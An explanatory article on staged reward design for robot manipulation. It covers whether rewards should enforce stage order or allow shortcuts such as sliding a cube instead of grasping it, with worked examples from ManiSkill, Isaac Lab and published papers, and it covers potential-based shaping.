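# Enforcing Stage Order or Permitting Shortcuts in Rewards for Multi-Phase Robot Manipulation

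## Staged rewards and what it means to skip a stage

A staged reward is a scoring rule for training a robot on a task with several phases. The designer divides the task into stages, such as reaching for an object, grasping it, lifting it, carrying it and placing it, and gives the robot some credit for each. A robot trained this way sometimes skips a stage and still completes a later one, for example by moving the object to its target without ever grasping it. Engineers disagree about whether a reward should allow this.

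### How a robot arm learns from reward

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, the program that controls the robot. At each time step, the policy receives an observation and outputs an action. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Each observation contained the joint angles and speeds and the positions of the two bricks, and each action set the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Many newer policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and a written instruction to actions.

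After each action, the training program computes a reward, which is a single number. In this kind of training, rewards are the only way the designer specifies what the robot should do. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting scene to the cut-off. In the brick experiments, an episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, with later rewards usually given less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received sixty steps from now counts for about 0.55.

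Most such training takes place in simulation, because running an untrained arm in a laboratory is expensive and unsafe. Unlike the real world, a simulator also gives the complete state of the scene at each instant, including the position of every object and every contact between surfaces. The reward can use all of this information even if the policy sees only camera images.

### A cube, a table and a marked region

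In one example task, a robot must move a small cube on a table into a circle marked elsewhere on the table. A designer might divide this task into five stages and write a stage indicator for each. A stage indicator is a test that uses simulator state or sensor data to check whether the robot has reached a given stage. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | Stage indicator | Robot carries the cube | Robot slides the cube |
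|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The gripper is within 2 cm of the cube | true | true |
| Grasp | Two fingers press on the cube from opposite sides | true | false |
| Lift | The underside of the cube is at least 3 cm above the table | true | false |
| Carry | Seen from above, the cube's centre is inside the circle | true | true |
| Place | The cube lies still in the circle and the fingers are clear of it | true | true |

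A further test, the success predicate, decides whether the task counts as done. Here it requires the cube to be at rest inside the circle. It does not require grasping or lifting, so the robot can succeed by either pushing the cube across the table or carrying it.

Small differences in the task can determine whether a robot can skip the grasp. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024), which presents a method for learning rewards from stages, uses a pick-and-place task whose goal is a random point in mid-air. The robot succeeds when the object is close to that point and both robot and object are stationary. Pushing the object along a table can't get it there, so the success predicate alone more or less forces a grasp. If the goal were on the table, the robot could push the object there without grasping it.

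The division into stages is also a choice. Mu and colleagues use three indicators for pick-and-place: the gripper grasps the object, the object is close to the goal, and everything is still. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides the same kind of task into Reach, Grasp, Transport and Place, and marks each transition by an event. Contact with the object ends Reach, lifting it above a small height ends Grasp, and bringing it within a margin of the goal ends Transport. The task succeeds when the robot has released the object and the object stays put in the goal region. If the code tests for release by checking only that the fingers are clear of the object, an object the robot never held will count as released.

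Mu and colleagues point out that these indicators are needed only during training. For training on a real arm, they suggest substitutes, such as touch sensors to detect a grasp and cameras to detect placement.

### Why designers reward stages at all

The simplest alternative is an outcome reward, which the robot receives only for final success. An untrained policy almost never receives it, so it has little to learn from. In the brick task, Popov and colleagues judged it very unlikely that an arm moving at random would grip one brick, lift it and line it up with the other within 7.5 seconds.

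The brick experiments show where the difficulty sets in. Popov and colleagues found that an outcome reward was enough to learn grasping alone, and enough to learn stacking when the brick was already in the gripper. For the two together it taught nothing. They then added rewards one at a time:

- With a reward for grasping, the arm learned to grasp, slowly.
- With a further reward for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but got no further.
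- It learned the whole task only when they also added terms that rose smoothly as the gripper neared the first brick, and as that brick neared the second.

Extra reward of this sort, for partial progress, is shaping.

How finely to divide the task seems to matter less than dividing it at all. The method of Mu and colleagues learns a smooth reward inside each stage, and when they merged the three pick-and-place stages into two, the resulting rewards still trained new policies, if less efficiently. With a single stage, training failed. Loosening the test for "object is placed" from 2.5 cm to 5 or even 10 cm made little difference. (They left the success predicate as it was.)

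As an alternative to stages, Popov and colleagues started episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some attempts began with the brick nearly in place. The outcome reward alone was then enough to learn the task within a million time steps. This method requires an existing controller or a human demonstrator.

Today's VLAs start with something similar, because they have already learned from demonstrations and succeed some of the time before reinforcement learning begins. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a VLA whose training reward comes from a single success or failure label per episode, plus a penalty of one for every step taken. This reward has no stages, so the same definition works for essentially any task. Stage signals can still help such models, at least on harder tasks. Xu and colleagues compared their stage-aware training with an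 earlier reinforcement-learning method on the same underlying VLA. Success rose from 64.0% to 92.7% at stacking cubes and from 32.0% to 89.7% at standing a peg upright. It barely changed at pushing a cube to a target, from 95.7% to 96.0%, because the task is short and the policy already performed it well.

Shaping typically changes which behaviour scores best, as Popov and colleagues warn, and a small mistake in it can ruin learning altogether. Once a reward has stages, the designer must also decide whether to enforce their order. A gate is a condition that withholds a reward term until an earlier stage indicator is true. For instance, the robot might get no reward for carrying the cube until its fingers have gripped it. Under strict gating, the robot gets no reward for a later stage or for final success unless it reached the earlier stages in order. The robot that slides the cube to the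 target then earns the reward for reaching the cube but none for getting it there. A permissive reward gives credit for the result, or for a later stage, whichever route the robot took. A design can also combine the two with a success override, a rule that gives the full reward whenever the success predicate is true, regardless of the stage terms.

### Three ways a stage can go missing

Suppose an episode log shows a robot at the goal and no grasp before that. This can have quite different causes, which need different fixes.

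The robot may have found another route to the result the designer wanted. A shortcut, used here as a neutral term, is a route that reaches a later stage without an earlier one. Sliding the cube is a shortcut. It is also an example of non-prehensile manipulation, which means moving an object without grasping it, by pushing, sliding, tipping or pivoting. Mu and colleagues found a cruder shortcut in a cabinet-opening task whose stages began with grasping the handle. On cabinets with a single door, the robot could kick the side of the door, and policies readily learned to do so from an outcome reward. The researchers removed those cabinets from the task set. The kick did open the door, however, and whether it is acceptable depends on things the success predicate leaves out, such as the condition of the door afterwards.

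Xu and colleagues say that the stages of pick-and-place follow a strict order, with Reach before Grasp and Grasp before Transport. That is true when the robot carries the object. But they also train on a task called Push, whose stages are Reach, Push and Goal. Sliding the object without grasping it would count as skipping a stage in pick-and-place, but it is the correct second stage in Push. Whether sliding skips a stage therefore depends on the designer's list of stages rather than on physics.

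A second possibility is that a test came out true when the state it was meant to detect was absent. In the brick experiments, the reward counted the brick as grasped if it was at least 3 cm above the table, because the designers assumed it could get there only if the arm was holding it. During development, Popov and colleagues saw the arm earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over instead, because the code computed the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. This is an exploit, a shortcut that earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. A gate that relied on the same faulty indicator would not have stopped it, because the flip would have opened the gate too.

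Success predicates can go wrong in the same way. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev et al., 2026), a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, counts an episode as successful if the task's condition holds at any step. Under this rule, a cube that rolled through the circle and off the table would count as delivered, unless the condition required the cube to be still.

A policy may also skip a stage simply because it is bad at the task. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures of robot policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. In one failure, the robot tries to pick up a black bowl, misses, and carries the empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. It gains nothing by skipping the grasp, and there was no reward to exploit because these policies had learned by imitating demonstrations. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action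 model* (2025), which describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on simulated household tasks, lists closing the gripper on empty air among the most frequent failures. The demonstrations contained almost no examples of a robot reopening its gripper after a miss, so the policy got stuck. Without any change to a reward, a hand-written rule that opened the gripper after a suspected miss roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where this failure was common.

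The same motion can be a failure or an exploit, depending on the reward. If a designer measured progress by the distance from the gripper to the plate instead of the intended distance from the bowl to the plate, an empty gripper would earn reward as it crossed the table, and training would reinforce this mistake.

The bungled grasp and the misread brick are clearly faults, but people disagree about the slid cube because the robot completed the task. The concern is that sliding may fail on a different table. It requires a flat, clear surface between the cube and the circle, so a raised rim around the circle would stop the cube, whereas a robot that lifts the cube would clear the rim. Training on one smooth table gives the policy no incentive to learn a method that also works with a rim.

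Policies that follow the stages in order can also learn narrowly. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which alters the LIBERO tasks to test what policies have memorised, reports one case in which experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and the robot still grasped at the spot where the bottle normally stood. The robot was following the approved sequence, including the grasp. Keeping the stages in order therefore does not guarantee that a skill will carry over to a new scene, though a route that avoids lifting does add a dependence on the surface.

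A reward that enforces stage order holds the robot to the designer's plan, even when there is a simpler way to do the job. Without that constraint, the robot may learn a route that works only in the setting where it was trained.

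## How rewards enforce the order of stages

A designer can require the robot to grasp the cube before moving it through the shaping terms, the success predicate, or a stored record of what has happened in the episode. This choice determines the reward for sliding the cube to the goal without grasping it. Some published reward functions give almost no reward for this, while others give little along the way but the full reward when the cube reaches the goal.

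### A grasp test in the shaping terms

PickCube is a basic task in ManiSkill, a simulator with a library of manipulation tasks. An arm has to bring a red cube to a target point marked by a green sphere. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*, the reward at each time step is a sum of four terms:

reward = (1 − tanh 5d) + g + g · (1 − tanh 5D) + p · (1 − tanh 5v)

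Here d is the distance from the gripper to the cube and D the distance from the cube to the target, both in metres, and v is the combined speed of the arm's joints. Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, each bracket equals 1 when its distance or speed is zero and shrinks towards 0 as that distance or speed increases. The stage indicator g is 1 while the gripper holds the cube, and the stage indicator p is 1 while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the target; both are otherwise 0. Multiplying the third term by g means the robot receives that term only while it holds the cube.

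A final line of code, the success override, sets the reward to 5 whenever the success predicate is true. The predicate requires the cube to be within 2.5 cm of the target and the arm to be almost still, but it does not require a grasp. The four terms add up to at most 4, so the reward per step is always higher for success than for any unfinished state.

Suppose the cube is 10 cm from a target at table height. A robot carrying it, with the gripper centred on the cube, earns 1 for reaching, 1 for grasping and 0.54 for closeness to the target, a total of 2.54. A robot pushing it, with the gripper 4 cm from the cube's centre, earns 0.80 whether the cube is moving towards the target or away from it, so the shaping gives the pushing robot no guidance. Once the cube is within 2.5 cm of the target, however, the pushing robot also earns the fourth term, because the code multiplies that term by p,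 not g. When the arm stops, the reward rises to 5, as it would after a carry.

The gate in PickCube makes sliding the cube harder to discover, but a policy that happens to push the cube into range still gets the full reward. Training will then reinforce the push.

The task itself prevents the robot from succeeding by sliding the cube to most targets. ManiSkill draws the target's height at random, up to 30 cm above the cube's resting height. A cube on the table can satisfy the success predicate only if that height is 2.5 cm or less, which is true of at most about one target in twelve. Another gap in the predicate is that it checks whether the arm is still but not whether the cube is. In principle, a cube that the robot tossed through the target would count as a success if the arm had already stopped.

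The same grasp-gated term appears in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_single_ycb*, which replaces the cube with objects of various shapes. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube*, where the robot is meant to slide the cube, gates progress reward on the gripper's position instead. The robot earns reward for moving the cube closer to the goal only while its gripper is within 1 cm of a pulling position, a point 1 cm beyond one face of the cube. A gripper centred on the cube is always more than 1 cm from that point, so a robot carrying the cube gets no credit for progress. On success, the reward is 3 whether the robot pulled or carried the cube.

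### Height as a substitute for the grasp

Detecting a grasp takes contact data, whereas a simulator can read off an object's height directly. Some designers therefore gate on height. Isaac Lab - Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task* describes a task from Isaac Lab, a widely used simulation framework, in which an arm learns to grasp an object and lift it to a target pose. In Isaac Lab's cube-lifting reward, the goal term reportedly pays only while the cube is above a minimum height. A term of this kind has the form

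goal term = [h > h_min] · f(D)

where h is the height of the cube, the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and f(D) grows as the cube nears the target. A cube that slides along the table never rises, so it earns nothing from this term at any point, even if it stops directly beneath the target. With no override in the reward, the gate is strict as far as sliding is concerned.

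Height is only indirect evidence of a grasp, as the flipped brick in Popov and colleagues' experiments showed. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, which documents a similar task in another framework, adds a second condition and gives the lifting reward only when the cube is higher than 4 cm and the hand is within 5 cm of it. The robot therefore can't get the reward by flinging the cube into the air, but it would still get it for balancing the cube on the back of its hand. The incentive to lift the cube without grasping it is considerable, because the lifting reward has a weight of 30 and the approach reward a weight of 1.5.

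The safe threshold depends on the size of the object. If the code measures height at the centre, a 4 cm cube lying flat has a height of 2 cm, and tipping it onto one corner raises that to about 3.5 cm, which is below the threshold. A 5 cm cube on its corner reaches 4.3 cm, which is above the threshold, so the robot could open the gate by tipping the cube without lifting it.

### A grasp test in the success predicate

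The designer can also make grasping a condition of success. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.digital_twins.so100_arm.grasp_cube* requires that the robot has lifted the cube, is grasping it, and has returned to a rest pose above the table, so a robot that only slides the cube cannot succeed, whatever the shaping terms are.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoorDex*, gate both the shaping and the success predicate. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with a five-fingered hand on three tasks. In the first, WalkGrab, the robot picks up a bottle from a side table while it keeps walking. The grasp indicator, written g again below, is true when the fingertips are on average less than 10 cm from the bottle and at least two of them, one being the thumb, press with a force above 1 newton. The main terms after the grasp are these, with ℓ for the height of the lift:

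| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | g | 100 |
| Lift | g × (ℓ as a share of 5 cm, at most 1), reduced for fast vertical motion | 100 |
| Sustained grasp | seconds held with ℓ above 1 cm, as a share of 1.5 s, at most 1 | 100 |
| Forward progress | forward speed of the bottle, up to 1 m/s, if g is true and ℓ is above 1 cm | 100 |
| Success | 1 if the robot has walked more than 2 m, ℓ is above 2 cm and g is true | 500 |
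| Passing the bottle without grasping it | 1 if this happens | −20 |

A robot that dragged the bottle across the tabletop with the side of its hand would get no reward from the terms in the first five rows of the table, however far it moved the bottle. It would still get some reward from other terms, for closeness to the bottle and fingertip contact.

Gating the shaping reward changes which behaviour the robot is likely to learn, but a slide that reaches the goal still counts as a success, both in training and in the reported results. Gating success changes the task, because the same slide then counts as a failure and the success rate measures how often the robot did the job in the prescribed way. A reader comparing success rates from two benchmarks needs to know whether each one gates success.

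Neither gate is enough for a robot to learn to grasp. Li and colleagues trained several versions of their robot on WalkGrab with the same task reward. Their full method, which builds on hand and body movements learned beforehand, succeeded in 55% of episodes. Two versions that controlled the finger joints directly reached the bottle in 96% and 100% of episodes, but they grasped it in 1% or fewer and never succeeded. In most episodes they slowed down or stopped beside the bottle, where the approach terms gave them reward. The gate withheld further reward until the robot grasped the bottle, but whether the robot could learn to grasp depended on the rest of the method.

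The second task, OpenFridge, has a weaker gate. The robot opens a refrigerator door while stepping backwards, and it receives the rewards for the door's angle and opening speed only while there is fingertip contact. Li and colleagues explain that this condition stops the robot from exploiting these rewards without touching the object. Under the same condition, the robot that kicked the door open in Mu and colleagues' cabinet task would not have received the door reward. But the condition doesn't require a grasp, so a robot that hooked one finger behind the handle would receive the same door reward as one that gripped it.

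The contact test also considers only the present moment, since the reward for the door's angle depends on how far open the door is now and whether a fingertip is touching now. A robot could shove the door open with its forearm, then put a finger on it and collect the reward, even though the finger did nothing to open it. This late contact would also satisfy the success condition, which requires an angle of at least 60° and half a second of contact while the door is at least 35° open. The robot would have to keep its hand near the handle throughout, because the episode ends if the hand strays too far.

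### When the last stage is letting go

In PickCube the robot may finish with the cube still in its gripper, so "grasped now" can stay true to the end. Placing an object normally means releasing it, which makes "grasped now" false, so a reward that depends on this test discourages the robot from completing the task.

Suppose the PickCube reward kept its four terms but not the override, and the task were to release the cube at the target. A robot that holds the cube motionless at the target would earn the maximum of 4 per step. If it opened its fingers and stayed where it was, g would fall to 0, removing both the grasping reward and the reward for closeness to the target. The robot would then earn only 2 per step, even though it had completed the task. Training on this reward would produce a robot that carries the cube to the target and keeps holding it.

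A height gate has the same defect when the goal is on the table, because the goal term disappears as the robot lowers the cube. A target in mid-air avoids this problem.

Mu and colleagues reprint a hand-written reward for opening cabinets, from an earlier version of ManiSkill, in which strict stage order conflicts with the task's last stage. The reward counts the door terms only when the fingers are within 1 cm of the handle. When the door is fully open and still, these terms are worth 5.5 points per step, and a robot that backs away from the handle loses all of them. Yet Mu and colleagues describe the last stage as releasing the handle and keeping the door steady. Releasing the handle would still count as success, since the success predicate tests only the door, but the reward has no override for success. The reward therefore gives nothing for a kicked-open door and also discourages the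 robot from letting go after a proper grasp.

StackCube, in which an arm stacks a red cube on a green one, has to solve this problem because its success predicate requires a release. The solution in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube* is a series of conditions, each of which overwrites the reward set by the ones before it:

| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
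| Always | 2 · (1 − tanh 5d), up to 2 |
| The gripper holds the red cube | 4 + (1 − tanh 5D), from 4 to 5 |
| The red cube is on the green cube | 6 + (openness + stillness) / 2, from 6 to 7 |
| Success: the red cube is on the green one, still, and released | 8 |

Openness measures how far apart the fingers are while they hold the cube, and is set to 1 once they let go. A robot holding the red cube motionless on top of the green one, with its fingers half open, earns 6.75. When it lets go and the cube stays put, the reward rises to 8. The grasp condition in the second row is then false, but this doesn't affect the reward because later rows have replaced that row's value.

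The overwriting removes the penalty for letting go, but also the only check on the grasp. The third row depends on the position of the red cube. The fourth also requires that the cube is still and that the gripper is not holding it, which a cube the gripper has never held can satisfy too. The loophole is small in StackCube because the centre of the red cube has to end up 4 cm higher than it started, and there are few ways to raise it without a grasp. If a designer copied these rules for a cube and a circle on a table, replacing "on the green cube" with "in the circle", a robot that slid the cube would earn up to 2 per step on the way, at least 6 as soon as the cube entered the circle, and 8 when it came to rest.

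A designer who wants to keep the override and exclude the slide therefore has to include the grasp in the predicate. The predicate can't require the robot to be holding the cube and to have released it at the same moment, so it has to refer to an earlier grasp.

### Keeping a record of earlier stages

The simplest way to record the grasp is a flag that starts at 0, switches to 1 when the robot first grasps the cube, and stays at 1 for the rest of the episode. Success requires the cube to be at rest in the circle, the fingers to be clear of the cube, and the flag to be 1. The robot can therefore release the cube without losing credit for the grasp, but it earns no final reward if it slid the cube all the way to the circle without grasping it.

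The robot can still get around a flag this simple by pinching the cube for one time step, letting go, and sliding it into the circle. Setting the flag only after a 3 cm lift would force the robot to pick the cube up, but it could then put the cube down and slide it the rest of the way. To prevent that, the code has to record whether the gripper was holding the cube when the cube entered the circle. Each stricter condition ties the reward more closely to one particular way of doing the task and adds another check that can misfire.

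Li and colleagues use this kind of record in their third task, WalkPickTurn, where the humanoid picks up a cube and turns 180° while holding it. A counter starts at stage 0, approaching the table. It advances to stage 1, grasping and lifting, when the open hand is just above the cube and the robot is standing steadily, and to stage 2, turning, when the robot has grasped the cube and raised it more than 10 cm. Each advance earns a bonus. The reward for facing the right way exists only in stage 2, so a robot that turned without the cube would earn nothing for the turn.

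Because the counter never goes down within an episode, a robot that lifted the cube, dropped it and then turned would still be in stage 2. To address this, Li and colleagues continue to reward holding and lifting in stage 2, penalise the robot when the cube is not raised, and count an episode as a success only if the robot keeps hold of the cube. In evaluation, the robot succeeded in 89% of episodes and dropped the cube in 10%.

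The policy must also receive this record as an input. Two moments in an episode can look identical, with the cube on the table and the gripper beside it, but earn different rewards because the robot lifted the cube earlier in one of them. Observations of the current scene alone cannot distinguish them. WalkPickTurn includes the current stage in the policy's inputs. Reward machines, which are small state diagrams that track events during an episode, generalise this idea.

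Li and colleagues found that learning this longer task from the starting pose alone was unreliable, so they also used the counter to save simulator states in which the robot had just entered a new stage. They began some later training episodes from these states. This works because the strict order ensures that the robot has already picked up the cube in every state saved at the start of the turn.

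### Ranking the stages without checking them

A program can also work out the stage from the current scene alone by taking the most advanced stage whose indicator is true. The stages are then ordered in that later ones give higher rewards, but nothing checks that the robot went through the earlier ones.

Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, trained robot arms to stack objects with slanted sides, narrow tops and other awkward shapes. They first trained expert policies in simulation with a shaped reward. That reward reportedly has several stages, each with its own score, and treats the highest stage scoring at least 0.1 as the active one. A natural way to turn such a rule into a single number, for N stages with scores between 0 and 1, is

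reward = (k − 1 + s) / N

where k is the number of the active stage and s is its score. For the cube and the circle there are five stages, and Carry is the fourth. If a sliding cube scores 0.5 on Carry, the reward is (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.7. A robot carrying the cube at the same distance from the circle earns 0.7 too. The formula gives the sliding robot credit for a grasp and a lift that never took place.

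A threshold as low as 0.1 can also be too easy to pass. If the score for Carry were PickCube's closeness term, 1 − tanh 5D, it would exceed 0.1 whenever the cube was within about 29 cm of the target. On a small table, the robot would then start in the fourth stage without having touched the cube. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the score for Carry at zero until the robot has done something to the cube, which in effect puts a gate inside the score.

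There is a good argument against a fixed sequence in Lee and colleagues' stacking task. In one of their five test combinations, the bottom object has sloping sides, and the robot often needs to tip it over with the top object before it can stack anything. A strict reach, grasp, lift and place sequence has no stage for this. Lee and colleagues judged success at the end of each 20-second attempt so that a stack that formed by accident and then collapsed would not count.

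The reward-learning method of Mu and colleagues, DrS, ranks stages in a similar way, and it goes further in ignoring a missing one. The reward for a state in stage k is

reward = k + α · tanh(C_k)

where C_k is the output of a classifier trained for stage k and α is 1/3. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the second part can never move the reward by more than a third of a point. Every state in stage 2 therefore pays more than every state in stage 1.

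The classifiers learn from whole attempts, each labeled with the highest stage that any of its states reached. The classifier for stage k uses attempts that got beyond stage k as good examples and the others as bad ones. An attempt that reaches the goal by sliding therefore becomes a good example for every stage before the one it ended in, including the stage in which the robot is supposed to be working towards a grasp. If training produced many such attempts, the classifier for that stage would learn to give higher scores to states that look like the start of a slide.

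The code that Mu and colleagues print for the cabinet task makes the same assumption explicitly. It computes two indicators, one for grasping the handle and one for the door being open enough, and sets the first to true whenever the second is true. A robot that kicks the door open is therefore counted as having grasped the handle. The hand-written reward for the same task gives that robot no reward for opening the door.

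The DrS rule, applied to a cube and a goal on the table, would still give a robot that slides the cube less reward on the way to the goal than one that carries it. Without a grasp, the sliding robot stays in stage 0 and earns at most a third of a point, while the carrying robot is in stage 1. When the cube gets close to the goal, the sliding robot moves straight to stage 2, and both robots then earn rewards on the same scale.

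### The slide under each design

The table applies each rule to an object that reaches its goal without being grasped or, in the door tasks, to a door that the robot opens without using its fingers.

| Design | Test for the earlier stage | Reward on the way | Reward at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube (ManiSkill) | Holding the cube now; shaping only | Up to 1 of 5 | 5 of 5, if the target is low enough |
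| StackCube's rules, moved to a circle on a table (ManiSkill) | Holding the cube now; later rows overwrite it | Up to 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Goal term gated on height (reportedly Isaac Lab) | Cube above a minimum height now | Approach term only | Approach term only |
| WalkGrab (Li and colleagues) | Grasp now; shaping and success | Approach and contact terms | The same; success is impossible |
| OpenFridge (Li and colleagues) | Fingertip contact now; shaping and success | Nothing for the door | Success, if a fingertip then touches the door for half a second |
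| Hand-written cabinet reward (Mu and colleagues) | Fingers at the handle now; no override | Nothing for the door | Nothing for the door until the fingers are at the handle |
| WalkPickTurn (Li and colleagues) | One-way stage counter | Terms of the stages before the turn | Nothing for the turn; no success |
| Highest active stage (reportedly Lee and colleagues) | None | The same as for carrying | Full reward |
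| DrS (Mu and colleagues) | None | Stage 0, below a carried cube | Highest stage, the same as for carrying |

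## When skipping a stage earns more reward

Training favours the route with the highest expected return, which is the total reward averaged over many attempts. That return depends on the reward code, how long each route takes and how often it works, so the robot may not learn to slide even when the reward permits it.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A robot has to move a cube into a circle and can do so in two ways.

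| Route | Takes hold of the cube | Finishes | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | never | step 40 | 0.90 |
| Grasp and carry | step 20 | step 60 | 0.95 |

Counting starts at step 0, and discounting multiplies a reward earned at step t by γᵗ. A failed attempt ends at the same step as a successful one, and the robot gets no second try. With an outcome reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns are

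push: 0.90 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.602

grasp: 0.95 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.520

The best policy pushes, even though pushing fails twice as often as grasping. Grasping takes twenty steps longer, which multiplies its reward by about 0.82, while its higher reliability multiplies the reward by only about 1.06.

Grasping earns more discounted reward than pushing only if γ²⁰ is greater than 0.90/0.95, which requires a discount factor above about 0.9973. At 0.999, pushing is worth 0.865 and grasping 0.895. The discount factor therefore decides whether the robot grasps or pushes here. At 0.99, pushing earns more reward even though grasping succeeds more often.

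### Paying for the grasp

Suppose the designer adds a one-time bonus b for grasping the cube, and the grasping route always earns it, even if the carry then fails. Grasping is now worth 0.520 + 0.818b, which exceeds 0.602 once b is above about 0.10, so a bonus of roughly a tenth of the final reward is enough to reverse the preference.

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, analyse this effect for subgoals that an agent can reach at most once per episode. Rewarding the subgoals keeps the agent on the shortest path if every path to the goal passes through all of them in order, but may draw it onto a longer path if it can skip some. They derive a condition under which the agent still heads straight for the goal. Under this condition, if both routes in the cube example are certain to succeed, the robot keeps pushing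 as long as the bonus is below about 0.149. The threshold is higher than 0.10 because grasping is no longer more reliable than pushing. Zhai and colleagues treat the longer path as a drawback, but a designer who wants the robot to carry the cube would add the bonus to encourage that path.

However, the robot gets the bonus for grasping the cube, not for carrying it. With b at 0.11, grasping and carrying earns about 0.61. A robot using the trick that defeats a simple grasp flag would earn slightly more, about 0.63, if it pinched the cube at step 20 and then pushed it into the circle by step 50 with probability 0.90. If the code also gave the bonus for every new grasp, a robot that released and regrasped the cube every five steps until step 100 would earn about 1.05 without delivering it. Zhai and colleagues give an extreme case in which the goal is worth 10, a repeatable subgoal is worth 100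 and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to stay at the subgoal forever.

Many benchmarks, including ManiSkill, give reward at every step. Suppose the episode runs to step 100 and the robot earns 1 for each step after success, with no discounting. Pushing then earns 0.90 × 60 = 54 on average, and grasping earns 0.95 × 40 = 38. A single undiscounted reward for success would have favoured grasping, which succeeds more often, but here each step saved earns another point. Grasping would earn more only if episodes lasted more than 420 steps.

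The designer could close the gap of 16 by rewarding the robot for each step it holds the cube. The robot holds it for 40 steps, from step 20 to step 60, so 0.4 per step makes the routes equal, and a higher reward makes grasping earn more. Above 0.95 per step, however, the robot would earn more by keeping hold of the cube for 80 steps and never letting go than by delivering it.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study of rewards written by language models. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, though it can still change which behaviour scores best, while a bonus paid at every step can favour delay. Zhai and colleagues found that such rewards can help or hurt in a small Pac-Man game. After 1,000 training episodes, the agent won 0.6% of games without a reward for eating food pellets and 78.0% with one. When they also rewarded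 it for each step it survived, it won 2.5%, because it concentrated on dodging the ghost.

### Shaping that leaves the preference unchanged

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. The reward paid for riding towards the goal and charged nothing for riding away, so the agent rode in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that the slides explain, give a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that is higher in more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

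F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_T, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because the first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and later terms cancel in the same way. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting scene. Every route's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and pushing still beats grasping by 0.082 whatever potential the designer picks.

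For example, let Φ be 0.5 while the gripper holds the cube, and 0 otherwise and at the end. The pushing robot never receives any shaping reward. The grasping robot receives the following:

| Moment | Shaping reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Takes hold at step 20 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495 | +0.405 |
| Holds the cube, steps 21 to 59 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 per step | −0.131 |
| Finishes at step 60 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.274 |
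| Total | | 0 |

The robot gets an immediate signal that grasping is promising, and then pays all of it back.

Ng and colleagues prove that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy. They also prove that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen adds that the shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even an inaccurate potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

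The number of stages completed can serve as a potential. Klassen describes a grid world from the original paper in which the task requires the agent to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag collected. A designer could count reaching, grasping and lifting in the same way, but if the success predicate allowed pushing, the robot would still do best by pushing.

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as the factor γ. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which presents a reward model for robot manipulation, first considers rewarding the plain increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), then adopts the discounted form. With the plain version, the grasping robot above would gain 0.5 at step 20 and lose 0.5 at step 60, but discounting would make the later loss smaller. The net gain of about 0.135 would raise the return from grasping to 0.655 and reverse the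 preference.

A nonzero potential at the end of an episode can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the shaped reward favours the state with no reward. Grześ therefore requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit. If holding the cube had a potential of 2 and the code failed to reset it to zero at step 100, holding the cube until time ran out would be worth about 0.7, more than either way of delivering it.

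Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave the potential in place at their step limit. Their episodes last up to 324 steps, and by then discounting has reduced the leftover term to about 4% of the potential. In a 100-step episode, the term would still be more than a third of the potential.

### Strict gating and the object that is too flat

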